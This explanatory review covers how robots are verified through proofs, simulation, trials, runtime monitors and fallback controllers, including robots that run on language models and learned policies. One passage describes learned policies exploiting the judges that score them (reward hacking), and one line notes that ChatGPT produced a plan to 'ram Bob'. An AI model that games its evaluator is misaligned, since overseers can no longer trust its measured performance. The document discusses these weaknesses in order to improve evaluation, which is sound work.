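|---|---|---|
| A robot is in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot is in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot is in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The robots broke the rule in both the simulations and the trials, but how badly they broke it differed. Abeywickrama and colleagues reported this difference instead of tuning the simulator to remove it, which makes the simulator's limits easier to judge. The PRISM results add little independent support, because the models came from the simulations. One real robot in front of the fire exit is enough to show that the fault exists, whether or not the other methods show it too.

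A separate camera system measured the robots' positions, so errors in their own sensors could not distort the result. The camera system sometimes lost track of robots, for example under a platform, and in the worst case it supplied positions only 79 percent of the time.

Simulations can also improve an estimate without any tuning. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation. They then run many more simulations and combine the results. In its simplest form, their estimate is

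average of the extra simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose the real robot succeeds in 54 of 60 paired trials, or 90 percent, and the simulated one in 48, or 80 percent. The simulator underestimates the success rate by ten percentage points. If 82 percent of the extra simulations succeed, adding those ten points gives an estimate of 92 percent for the real robot. The paired trials correct the simulator's bias, and the extra simulations cover situations that the 60 trials missed.

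The gain depends on whether the simulator fails in the same cases as the robot. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In one experiment, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved about a quarter of the real trials. In another, the correlation was close to zero, and the simulations did not help. More simulated runs cannot solve this problem, because the uncertainty about the simulator's bias depends on the number of real trials.

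Pairing would be harder for handovers, because the simulator would have to reproduce what a particular volunteer did. The BERT 2 researchers could not tell from their recordings how hard people had pulled. A force sensor in the object would have measured this, and they would not have had to find the weakest pull by trial and error.

The methods can check different things instead of all estimating the same number. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on synthesized controllers for a flying robot, applies each method to a different step between the strategy and the machine. A proof shows that a simplified version of the strategy has the same traces as the original. Simulations with forced failures test whether the program reacts to each outcome as the strategy requires. Flights test whether the real robot carries out the program's responses, and in several flights it recovered after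 briefly losing its position signal. The paper describes the flights as qualitative evidence, not as an estimate of reliability. This approach avoids the problem of models tuned to agree, but only one method checks each step, so the others would not expose a mistake in that check.

### Which method to use first, and which to doubt

Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, found that developers had no guidelines for choosing a formal method and no general framework for combining several. Webster and colleagues allow proof, simulation and trials to be done in any order, but recommend starting with abstract methods so that engineers commit expensive resources gradually. In their study, the model checker PRISM built each version of the model in at most 90 seconds and checked each property in under a minute. A simulated handover took 69 seconds, so 500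 took almost ten hours. Trials with people needed volunteers, training and ethics committee approval.

Their experience suggests a slightly different order for a robot that already exists:

1. Build a small formal model and look for faults in the logic of the program.
2. Measure uncertain physical quantities on the robot without people, as the researchers did for dropped objects. Had they done this first, they would not have needed to guess those values in either model.
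3. Run the real program in simulation, including people who do not cooperate.
4. Write down what both models predict for the trial, then run the trial.
5. Correct the models, and use them for the cases that the trial could not cover.

If the main uncertainty is how people behave, for example whether nurses mind a robot's announcements, it makes more sense to start by observing them, because a detailed model of the wrong behaviour would be wasted effort.

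When results disagree, the kind of disagreement indicates where to look first.

| Disagreement | Look first at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure occurs in simulation or trials but never in the formal model | Events missing from the model | The dropped object |
| The same failure occurs at different rates | Any rate that is a guess or a default | Drops in 20% of simulations and 3% of real runs |
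| Individual rates match but overall results do not | How the model combines events | Repeated sensor readings |
| A requirement holds in simulation but fails in trials | The checker, then the physics | Handing over to a person who is ready |
| A failure occurs only in simulation | Whether there were enough trials to reveal it | The crash |
| Results differ by less than sampling error | Nothing yet | 88 of 100 and 439 of 500 |

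A failure that occurs only in trials may also come from a physical effect the simulator leaves out. Even exhaustive simulation will not reveal such a failure, as *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) points out. Trials are usually the best evidence of what happened, but they can mislead, for example if the volunteers are unlike the people who will use the robot.

If engineers run out of time before the results agree, Webster and colleagues suggest that they can use the lowest figure. Results of 92, 98 and 93 percent would support the statement that reliability is at least 92 percent. This is safe only if at least one method does not overestimate reliability, and all three may overestimate it if they leave out the same thing. None of BERT 2's three success rates, for instance, accounts for a person who looks away at the wrong moment.

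## Checking robots that run on language models and learned policies

The methods described so far need a program that an engineer can read, such as the Care-O-bot's 31 rules. Many newer robots have no such program. In some, a large language model, trained on text to predict what comes next, writes a new plan for every request. In others, a *learned policy* turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement. A learned policy is a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error.

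Proof becomes much harder, partly because the network consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "never enter during a meeting". The output can also vary, so the same request may lead to a different plan tomorrow. The biggest obstacle is probably the number of possible inputs. The coffee robot's queue had three relevant cases, but even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and no formula picks out the ones that show people reading in silence.

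Engineers can still obtain some guarantees, depending on how much they leave to the model.

| Arrangement | What engineers can guarantee | What they have to trust or measure |
|---|---|---|
| A model proposes a plan, and a checker accepts or rejects it | An accepted plan obeys the checker's rules | The rules, and the checker's version of the plan |
| A model translates an instruction into temporal logic, and a planner satisfies the formula | The plan satisfies the formula on the robot's map | The formula, the map and the robot's skills |
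| A learned policy acts, and a judge scores the results | Nothing about a single run, only a success rate with a margin of error | The judge, and how closely the tests resemble the workplace |

### A language model with a checker

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines GPT-4 with a model checker. The system plans everyday tasks and does not control a robot, but a robot's errands could be planned the same way. In one scenario, a counsellor has to escort three relatives, A, B and C, one at a time from a waiting room to a counselling room. B is in conflict with both A and C, so B may not be with either of them unless the counsellor is present.

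1. The user describes the task, and GPT-4 writes a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the rules from the description, translates them into LTL and then into PRISM's input language, and puts them back into English. The user ticks the correct rules and asks for new versions of the others.
3. The user sets a slider for each rule to show how strict it is.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan for the model checker, which reports any broken rules.
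5. GPT-4 revises the plan, with up to three attempts in all. If none passes, the user can change the rules.

A plan that works is to take B first, then take A and bring B back, then take C, and finally return for B. One participant in the study had not thought of bringing anyone back until the system suggested it.

A perfect checker never accepts a bad plan, so a poor planner only wastes time. A checker that makes mistakes can let a bad plan through, for example if it accepts every good plan and one bad plan in ten, and the model keeps trying until a plan passes.

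| Good plans among those proposed | Bad plans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 12% | 42% |

The last row uses a figure that Lee and colleagues cite for GPT-4's average success rate on planning tasks. Newer models plan better, but the calculation shows why a checker's error rate matters.

VeriPlan's checker can make such mistakes because it depends on GPT-4's translations. The formula that Lee and colleagues print as a template for the family's rule has a serious fault. If A, B, C and K mean that each relative and the counsellor are in the waiting room, it reads

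¬((A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C)) U (A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ K)

Everyone starts in the waiting room, so the right-hand side of the "until" formula is true at the first moment. That satisfies the formula whatever happens afterwards, and a plan that leaves A and B alone together would pass. A correct rule for the waiting room is G(((A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C)) → K), and the counselling room needs a similar one. The template for a dinner party on Wednesday at six is also too weak, because a party on Thursday satisfies it.

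Users are unlikely to notice such faults because they see GPT-4's English version, which may describe the intended rule instead of the formula. A simple precaution is to test each rule by giving the checker a plan that obviously breaks it and seeing whether the checker reports the violation.

VeriPlan's sliders also leave a gap, because a plan that breaks a rule set below 100 percent still counts as valid. The less strict a rule is, the less likely VeriPlan is to check it at all. One participant chose 70 percent for the rule that nobody travels without the counsellor. That flexibility is useful for a weekly schedule, but a hospital should not let users relax its safety rules.

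### What the VeriPlan study measured

Twelve people aged 19 to 48 each worked on two of three scenarios, which also included cooking a dinner and planning a week. In each scenario they used four versions of the system and rated them on seven-point scales. The table gives p-values for the comparisons in which the full system scored significantly higher.

| Full system compared with | Perceived quality | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
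|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | not significant | 0.047 | not significant |
| No rule translator | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Language model alone | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Ease of use did not differ significantly. The evidence for the sliders is weak, because a p-value of 0.047 is easy to get by chance when a study makes twelve comparisons. (The test corrects for the three comparisons within each measure, but not for having four measures.)

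These are all opinions. Lee and colleagues did not report how many plans were correct, so the study shows that people preferred the checked system but does not show that it gave them better plans.

A model checker is of little use to people who know that its rules are wrong. The version without the rule translator still had a model checker, but participants could not correct the rules it used. Five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong, and one of them explained that they would have to check every solution themselves anyway.

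### From an instruction to a formula

A language model can also translate the request and leave the planning to an algorithm. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, called LIMP. GPT-4 turns an instruction into an LTL formula, and image-recognition models find the objects named in the instruction on a map the robot has made. A planner then converts the formula into an automaton and works out a route and a sequence of actions that satisfy the formula.

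The researchers tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments and compared it with two systems that used GPT-4, one to plan the steps and the other to write control code. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the share of successful plans for each type of instruction.

| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | GPT-4 plans | GPT-4 writes code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
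| Complex or indirect language | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order combined with spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

LIMP produced a successful plan for about 118 of the 150 instructions, compared with 95 and 82 for the other systems. Its advantage comes almost entirely from instructions about order and avoidance, which temporal logic expresses well. A successful plan here is one that meets every constraint in the instruction, so these figures don't measure how often a robot completed the errand.

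Quartey and colleagues describe LIMP's plans as correct by construction, but this guarantee covers only the step from the formula to the plan, and about one in five plans was wrong. They state that correctness is relative to the translated formula, to where the system has located the objects, and to the model of the robot's actions. All the systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably make fewer translation errors.

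The planner also handles only formulas that a finite run can satisfy. It can make the robot avoid an object during an errand, but a permanent rule such as G(meeting → ¬inRoom) needs another method.

### Where the translation fails

Some errors are in the formula itself. In LIMP's main example, the robot has to take a plush toy to a whiteboard and "watch out for the robot in front of the toy". With shorter names, the published formula is

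F(nearToy ∧ F(pickToy ∧ F(nearBoard ∧ ¬nearRobot ∧ F release)))

This formula requires the robot to be clear of the other robot only when it reaches the whiteboard, so a route that passes close to the other robot on the way could still satisfy it. LIMP keeps its distance only because its planner treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for the whole trip, and another planner might not. Using ¬nearRobot U nearBoard for that part of the trip would express the person's request better.

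Other errors occur when people leave part of a request unstated. In one instruction, the speaker mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put "something I would like" on the sofa. LIMP scores lower on indirect language because its translation is not designed to infer which objects would qualify, whereas a language model that plans freely can guess.

Spatial words such as "left of" and "in front of" depend on the viewpoint, and LIMP interprets them from the origin of its map. A nurse facing the other way may therefore get the wrong one of two trolleys, even though the formula contains her exact words. Quartey and colleagues found that the main source of error in locating objects was misclassification by the image-recognition models. Users can inspect the result in a 3D view but cannot correct it there.

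Speech is also ambiguous about order. In an example from *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026), somebody asks a hospital robot to deliver medication to one room and make sure that a patient in another gets dinner. The speaker could mean F medication ∧ F dinner, which allows either order, or F(medication ∧ F dinner), which requires the medication first.

A detailed step-by-step program can make a robot take unnecessary steps. If the steps are to collect the medication, go to room 1201 and hand it over, a robot that meets the patient in the corridor may still go to the empty room first. Li and Porfirio's interface therefore removes steps that later ones imply, and asks whether the user cares about an action or only its result. It also lets users relax the order of the steps. This takes a little longer than giving a command, but it settles questions that a better translation model could not reliably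 answer from the command alone.

Human review can catch some of the remaining errors, and LIMP's design supports it better than VeriPlan's. LIMP converts the structure of the automaton into English by fixed rules, so users read what the formula requires, not a language model's account of it. They still have to notice anything the formula leaves out. The success rates above are for first translations, before any human correction.

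### Judging a learned policy by its results

A learned policy has no plan or formula for engineers to check, so they have to watch what it does and score it, and the scoring can introduce errors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and groups them by who or what supplies the judgement.

| Judge | What a good score asserts | How it goes wrong |
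|---|---|---|
| A person | The robot did what the person understands the task to be | People can be inconsistent, and studies rarely report how often they are wrong |
| A written rule | The run, or its final state, meets a stated condition | The condition omits part of the task, or sensors misread the state |
| A trained model | The behaviour looks like success or progress | The robot, room or video differs from the training data |
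| The policy's own signals | The policy is confident, or the situation is familiar | A failure that looks familiar gets a good score |

People give the most direct judgement, but they are expensive and cannot score every movement. The policy's own signals are always available and take almost no extra resources to collect, but they describe the policy rather than the task. Wan and colleagues find that, across all four groups, judgements that take fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often are harder to connect to real success.

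Written rules give the strongest guarantees, though mostly in simulation, where a program can read the exact position of every object. Many benchmarks use a rule that checks only the final state, so a robot that places a plate correctly passes even if it knocks over a cup on the way. In benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer, so a hospital should ask for both task-completion and safety scores.

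Models trained to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded save a lot of labour. One system that Wan and colleagues describe ran a real robot unattended for 24 hours and used a classifier to score each attempt. But general-purpose models used as judges make errors that people avoid, such as accepting a failed attempt to open a drawer. Some researchers use one model to generate video of the robot's run and a second to score it. One such judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated video and real recordings. For two other systems, nobody had measured the judge's errors on generated video.

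An overall success rate can hide these errors. Suppose a judge recognises 95 percent of successes but also accepts 20 percent of failures. If the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, the judge reports 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, which matches the true rate because the two kinds of error cancel out. If the robot then moves to a more cluttered ward and succeeds only 50 percent of the time, the judge reports 57.5 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore want both error rates reported separately, along with the number of trials.

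A policy trained against a judge learns whatever the judge rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with other judges that were not used in training. If the score rises from 60 to 90 percent with the original judge but only from 60 to 70 percent with the others, the other judges confirm only a third of the improvement. Wan and colleagues know of no shared benchmark that measures how easily policies can exploit a robot judge.

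### An office robot that meant well

Even a reliable judge of task success would have missed the faults in Alice, an office robot built for a three-year research consortium. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes Alice inviting a man to play a game. When he replied, "Maybe later," Alice turned away, stopped, said "No worries, it's all good", and drove off after a pause, so that it seemed to be sulking.

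A configuration file originally put the reply before the turn. The team then added a language model to make the replies more natural, but this made them slower to produce. To avoid an awkward wait, the team let speech and movement run in parallel, and the turn finished first, even though each component worked as programmed. Checking the requirement ¬turnAway W reassured, which says that the robot must not turn away before it has spoken, would have caught the fault regardless of the reply's wording.

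On another occasion, a host asked Alice to tell him when the consortium's manager arrived. The two men had been talking for about ninety seconds when Alice came over and announced the manager's arrival. This would pass a rule that checks whether the message was delivered. Alice had no record of why the host wanted the message, and nothing in her software checked whether it was still needed before she spoke.

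Khalastchi draws five lessons from the project.

| Lesson | Example |
|---|---|
| Treat attention as a limited resource | Alice offered to help when people who were only talking about her said her name |
| Treat stored knowledge as evidence, not fact | A user could confirm a change to Alice's records, but that did not make it true |
| Keep a task's purpose as well as its trigger | The announcement of the manager |
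| Check social effects, and their order, when acting | The badly timed reassurance, and a coffee run through a freshly mopped corridor |
| Separate proposing an action from carrying it out | Asked for a plan to "ram Bob", ChatGPT produced a plausible one (no robot was involved) |

Khalastchi also proposes a review method called TRACE. Engineers choose something the robot does to a person, keep the request the same, and change one fact. They then follow that fact through the system to see whether it can still change what the robot does. He applies the method to another group's published design. In that design, a robot on its way to remind somebody about medication finds a door closed and takes a detour. If the person takes the medication in the meantime, the robot gives the reminder anyway. Code released later included an action for asking a question, which the robot could have used to check,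 but the published plan did not use it.

TRACE would work well as a source of simulation tests, because changing a fact halfway through a run is easy in a simulator and random tests may rarely do it at the right moment. The evidence for the lessons is anecdotal. Khalastchi describes his own project in a paper submitted for publication, relies on incidents that people remembered, and gives no success rates, so the paper shows that such failures happen but not how often.

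Reliable success rates are hard to compile from existing studies. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies, found through a July 2025 search, of people interacting with robots that use language models. Most of the studies were exploratory, and their set-ups, methods and measures varied widely. A success rate from one study therefore can't simply be compared with a rate from another, let alone applied to a robot in a hospital corridor.

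### Whether a verified layer is enough

Probabilistic behaviour alone is a poor reason to refuse to certify a controller like this. The reception robot's speech recognition was also unreliable, but engineers could still prove that the robot would serve a visitor with a given probability, because they had a model of how often recognition failed and what happened next. They usually have no such model for a learned policy, so they have to rely on trials instead of proof.

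Showing that a robot rarely fails takes many trials. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing that it fails at most once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The result applies only to the version tested, under similar conditions, so if the supplier retrains the policy every month, the count arguably restarts each time.

The opposing view is that the policy needs no certificate if a verified layer around it blocks every harmful action. Only the layer then has to be proved safe. It can be small and readable, and the proof holds whatever the policy proposes. Wan and colleagues describe such a layer, by Thumm and Althoff, for a robot arm next to a person. It allows a movement only if the arm can stop completely before the person could get within its range. In simulations with recorded human motion, the layer also improved the policy, because collisions no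 longer cut training runs short.

Such a proof assumes that the robot knows where the person is and how its own arm moves. The layer may also contain a neural network. In one method from the survey, the theorem covers an exact mathematical function, but the robot uses a network that approximates it. The experiments left out the extra check needed to extend the guarantee to the network. An engineer who buys a "verified" layer should ask which parts of it the proof covers.

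A layer can also enforce only what it can detect, and it works by preventing actions, such as an arm moving too close to a person. It cannot make a policy finish a delivery. A limit on speed or distance would not have stopped Alice from announcing a visitor who had already arrived.

Alice's developers used a different kind of layer for requests, in which a language model matched whatever people said to a fixed set of templates, such as "where is <who>". Each template led to behaviour that the developers had approved, and Alice could decline an unfamiliar request. This restores much of what the earlier methods need, because the robot again has a readable program with a limited number of actions. Engineers can treat the language model as part of the environment, assume it may choose any approved action at any time, and use a model checker to prove that none of these choices breaks a rule.

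This approach limits the robot to behaviours that developers have foreseen and written by hand. The proof also does not rule out wrong choices within the approved set. If the model mistakes "Bill" for "Bob", the robot takes the bottle to the wrong person without breaking any rule. Alice's software stored earlier matches to save time, so one wrong match could keep causing the same error. Measuring how often such errors happen would require trials.

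On balance, a verified layer is enough for requirements that forbid something the robot can reliably detect, such as moving fast near a person. For these requirements, it is much stronger evidence than any realistic number of trials. To judge whether the robot can find the right patient, understand a request or choose a good moment to speak, a buyer also needs success rates for the version on offer, judged by people in a similar workplace.

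## Monitoring the robot while it works

*Runtime verification* checks a robot continuously by comparing its current run with a formal specification. A verified layer around a learned policy needs this kind of checking, and so does anyone who wants to know whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Runtime verification covers one run instead of every possible run, so it avoids state explosion, and it works even if nobody can read the robot's program. But a monitor can check only what has happened so far, and only from the signals it receives.

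### From a formula to a monitor

An LTL formula describes an infinite trace, and a monitor sees only the beginning of one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use three verdicts for this situation:

- *True* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula
- *False* if every possible continuation violates it
- *Not yet known*, written "?", in all other cases

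The monitor itself is a small machine that reads the robot's state at each step and outputs a verdict. For the handover formula, gripping U workerHolds, it works like this:

| Verdict so far | What the monitor reads | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ? | The worker has hold of the part | True |
| ? | Only the robot has hold of it | ? |
| ? | Neither has hold of it | False |
| True or false | Anything | Unchanged |

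Tools can generate such machines automatically. The procedure in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) starts with two automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. The verdict is false once no continuation can satisfy the formula, true once none can satisfy the negation, and "?" as long as both remain possible.

Another technique, *formula progression*, rewrites the formula after each step. For example, when somebody presses stop, G(stopPressed → X ¬moving) becomes ¬moving ∧ G(stopPressed → X ¬moving), so the robot must be still at the next step and the rule continues to apply. Amjad and colleagues prove that this technique gives the correct verdicts, provided the tool simplifies formulas well enough.

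A verdict of true or false is final, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out. A monitor that reports an interrupted meeting on Monday will still output "false" on Friday, so engineers who want to count violations have to restart it after each one.

### Requirements that a monitor can never decide

A monitor for G(meeting → ¬inRoom) outputs "false" as soon as the robot is in the room during a meeting, but after a year without a violation it still outputs "?". A monitor for F atDock outputs "true" as soon as the robot is at its dock. Until then it outputs "?", because the robot may yet return there.

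A monitor for G(request → F delivered) can never reach either verdict because, whatever has happened so far, the robot might still deliver every parcel or might stop delivering tomorrow. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives a similar example, in which something has to happen infinitely often, and describes its monitor as not very useful in practice.

A deadline solves this problem, because the monitor can report a violation if the requirement hasn't been met by then. The dressing requirements that say "eventually" therefore need a deadline, unless they apply only in a mode that ends.

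The word "immediately" causes the opposite problem. One requirement for a dressing robot is that it must stop in the same step in which it loses track of the user. A real arm takes a moment to stop, so a monitor with short steps would report a violation nearly every time. The engineer has to replace "immediately" with a time limit that the arm can meet and that is still safe.

A monitor may also give no verdict because it cannot observe the relevant fact. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats a verdict as what an observer can know from the available signals. Suppose a pressure sensor in the gripper sticks at a plausible value. If its readings never differ from those of a working sensor, no monitor that depends on them can detect the fault. If they eventually differ, a monitor can detect it, but one of Bollig's examples shows that there may be no upper limit on how long detection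 takes. Engineers should therefore cause such faults on purpose and measure the delay.

### A monitor on the robot's message system

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. An early monitoring tool, ROSRV, replaces the central node that the others use to find one another, so that all messages pass through monitors. ROSMonitoring, a later and separate tool, keeps the central node and redirects only the channels that the engineer selects. The monitor passes each message to a separate program, the *oracle*, which checks it against the formula (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, 2024). The monitor can then either log the verdict and publish a warning, or filter out any message that violates the formula.

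*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a framework that generates these monitors from FRET requirements, so engineers do not have to write them by hand. According to Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues, the framework reports violations but cannot block them.

Messages can reach a monitor in the wrong order. When Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues monitored a drone's battery warnings, the warning often arrived before the battery reading that had caused it, so the monitor reported false violations in every run. Sorting the messages by the time they were sent removed these errors, but the monitor had to wait until it had a message from every channel. One channel was used so rarely that about 60 battery readings passed before sorting could catch up, a delay that is acceptable for a log but too long for a monitor that has to stop a robot arm.

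*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to *actions*, the ROS term for longer tasks such as driving to a room. An action involves a request, an acceptance, progress messages and a result, and the monitor has to recognise which messages belong to the same action. Deleting a message is not enough. If the monitor deletes a progress message, the robot keeps driving, and if it deletes a request, the program that sent it waits for an answer.

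| When the monitor finds a violation | What it does |
|---|---|
| A program requests an action | Rejects the request, so the action never starts |
| The robot has just accepted the action | Cancels it and reports it as rejected |
| The action is under way | Tries to cancel it and withholds the progress message |
| The result arrives | Reports the action as aborted |

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Standard software packages control the driving and the arm separately, and neither takes account of the other. The monitor enforces three rules:

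- G(driveRequest → (armFolded ∨ armInCarryPose))
- G(armRequest → ¬driving)
- G(openGripperRequest → ¬driving)

In one scenario, the robot has to carry a box five metres, and after two metres a program sends a request to open the gripper. The monitor keeps the gripper closed and the robot continues to its destination, whereas without the monitor it drops the box. The researchers did not test whether the monitor rejects a drive request when the arm is in the wrong position.

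The rules can also allow the arm to unfold while the robot drives. If the arm receives its command just before the drive request, it may still be folded when the monitor checks it, so the monitor allows both requests. Requiring that no arm movement is under way when driving starts would prevent this, and the monitor already has the information needed to check it.

Monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for a single pair of programs. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds more per action. The median slowdown was a factor of 6.5. This factor is high because the test actions only calculated short sequences of numbers. When a robot drives for twenty seconds, an extra 8 milliseconds hardly matters. However, the oracle in these tests approved everything without evaluating a formula, and the actions ran one after another, so delays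 may well be longer on a busy robot.

### A simple controller that can take over

A monitor for "the robot never falls down the stairs" outputs "false" only after the robot has fallen. To prevent the fall, it has to intervene earlier and have something safe to switch to. Engineers therefore often pair a complex controller, such as a learned policy, with a simple, verified one. The complex controller normally drives the robot, and the simple one takes over when the monitor detects the robot getting too close to danger.

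This works under three conditions:

1. There is a set of *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can always keep the robot safe.
2. The monitor switches while the robot is still in this set. At each check, it has to ask whether anything the complex controller might do before the next check could take the robot out of the set.
3. The switch works even if the complex controller has crashed or keeps sending commands.

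Suppose a robot moves at up to 1.0 m/s, needs 0.15 metres to brake, and checks its distance from the stairs every 0.1 seconds. A state is recoverable if the robot is at least 0.15 metres from the edge. The monitor has to switch at any distance below 0.25 metres, because the robot can cover 0.10 metres before the next check and must still have 0.15 metres left to brake. If the monitor switched only below 0.15 metres, it would do nothing at 0.20 metres, and at the next check the robot could be 0.10 metres from the edge, too close to brake. With the 0.25-metre threshold, a robot that starts in a recoverable state will still be in one at every check, whatever the complex controller does.

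Control should return to the complex controller only at a greater distance, perhaps half a metre. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate several times a second at the edge of the stairs.

Companies announced safety computers for humanoids in 2026, but so far only the makers' descriptions are available. Mint reports that Nvidia has a new safety system based on its Blackwell chips. Amit Goel, who is responsible for robotics at Nvidia, says the system interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it work. Fort Robotics makes controllers and software that combine data from the robot with data from cameras and sensors around the workspace. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, says the aim is to provide information about people's positions and poses that is reliable enough for a robot's safety decisions. Mint gives no test results for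 either product.

Goel also says that the safety system and the robot's main system need to exchange a lot of information. This may prevent many unnecessary stops, but it makes the safety system harder to verify, and errors in the main system could affect it too. External sensors protect better against a fault in the robot's own cameras, as long as the robot treats losing its connection to those sensors as a hazard.

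### How far away the robot must stay

The person near a robot also moves, so the stairs calculation needs another term. Standards for collaborative robots call the resulting method *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot has to slow down or stop if the distance to a person falls below

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + A

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is its stopping time and B is its stopping distance. The term A covers errors in the measured positions and the distance a hand can reach into the area before the sensors detect it.

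| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot keeps moving while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot brakes | given | 0.15 |
| Allowances | given | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

More than half of the distance S comes from the person's walking speed, which the robot cannot change. But a slower robot can stop sooner, so the person walks less far towards it before it stops. At half its original speed and with the same braking force, the robot stops in 0.15 seconds over about 0.04 metres, and S falls to 0.69 metres. A robot that slows down as people approach can therefore keep working in places where a robot with a single speed would have to stop.

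Every delay in the monitor counts as reaction time. With these speeds, 20 extra milliseconds add about 5 centimetres.

The result depends on the person's assumed speed of 1.6 m/s. If somebody runs at 3 m/s, the required distance is 1.65 metres. The robot also has to detect the person at that distance. It can't do that if they come round a corner half a metre away, so it should approach blind corners slowly.

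### When stopping is the dangerous response

Engineers can treat standing still as safe for most wheeled robots, but a two-legged robot needs power to stand. Mint quotes Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore as saying a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". The robot's emergency controller has to keep it balanced, or at least control the fall, and such a controller is much harder to verify than a brake.

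The founder of Neura Robotics says that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. Somebody whose foot is under the robot would still be hurt. Dexmate avoids the problem by building robots with arms on a wheeled base, which holds the battery and so keeps the centre of gravity low.

A wheeled robot can also stop in the wrong place. If a delivery robot freezes in a doorway because a sensor has failed, it may hold up a hospital bed or block people's way out during a fire alarm. The robot should therefore check its sensors, its battery and the space beyond the door before it enters. Some faults will still occur in the doorway, so the robot also needs a way to drive out at very low speed, and staff need to be able to release its brakes and push it aside.

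Blocking an action can be as harmful as stopping. The rule that keeps the gripper closed while the robot drives protects the box, but it would reject a request to open the gripper when somebody's sleeve is caught in it. In that case, the monitor should cancel the drive, then let the gripper open. Engineers should put every fallback through the same hazard analysis as the robot's normal actions.

### Asking, apologising and calling a colleague

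Braking does not help a robot that has interrupted a conversation, but the robot can stop talking, apologise briefly and wait. A spoken apology can make matters worse, for example if it is addressed to a nurse who is still on the phone. In that case, a light or a message on the robot's screen would be better.

Asking the person is useful when the robot has detected a problem but cannot tell what they want, such as when somebody lets go of a parcel during a handover. The robot needs a limit on how many questions it asks, because each one takes up somebody's time. Once it reaches the limit, it can call a colleague.

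The program can guarantee that the robot calls, but not that anyone comes. This is the same difficulty as with the worker who has to reach out for the part, and a deadline helps here too:

G(callStaff → F≤2 min (staffAnswered ∨ nextPersonCalled))

A monitor can check this formula. The robot should also wait where it blocks nobody. If the log records twenty calls for help a day, answering them has become part of the staff's job, and the hospital should count that work as a drawback of the robot.

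### Runtime verification in assistive dressing

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) combines fallbacks of this kind with probabilities that the robot updates as it works. If its force sensors indicate that the garment has snagged, the robot asks the user for help, changes its movement or aborts the task. If the user reports pain, it slows down and, if necessary, stops. The researchers report that these responses worked in physical trials with simulated snags, but leave the details to another paper.

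A second layer estimates what is likely to happen next. It uses a Markov chain with ten stages, such as dressing, possible snag, request for help and abort. Running a model checker during dressing could take too long, so the researchers use one beforehand to derive formulas in which the uncertain probabilities are variables. The robot then only has to insert its current estimates. With equal weights for all observations, the estimate of a probability after k observations is

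c/(c + k) × initial estimate + k/(c + k) × observed frequency

The constant c sets the weight of the initial estimate. If the initial estimate for a snag is 0.1, c is 10, and four of the first ten observations are snags, the new estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. The actual method gives recent observations more weight, so it responds faster when a user gets tired. If a calculated risk exceeds its limit, for example 0.5 for an undetected snag that gets worse, the robot becomes more compliant or aborts.

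Rafiq and colleagues tested this layer only by evaluating the formulas for many combinations of values, not with people. They found that reliable help from the user can make up for poor recovery by the robot, and vice versa. This is plausible, but it follows from the model's assumption that either the user or the robot can resolve the snag.

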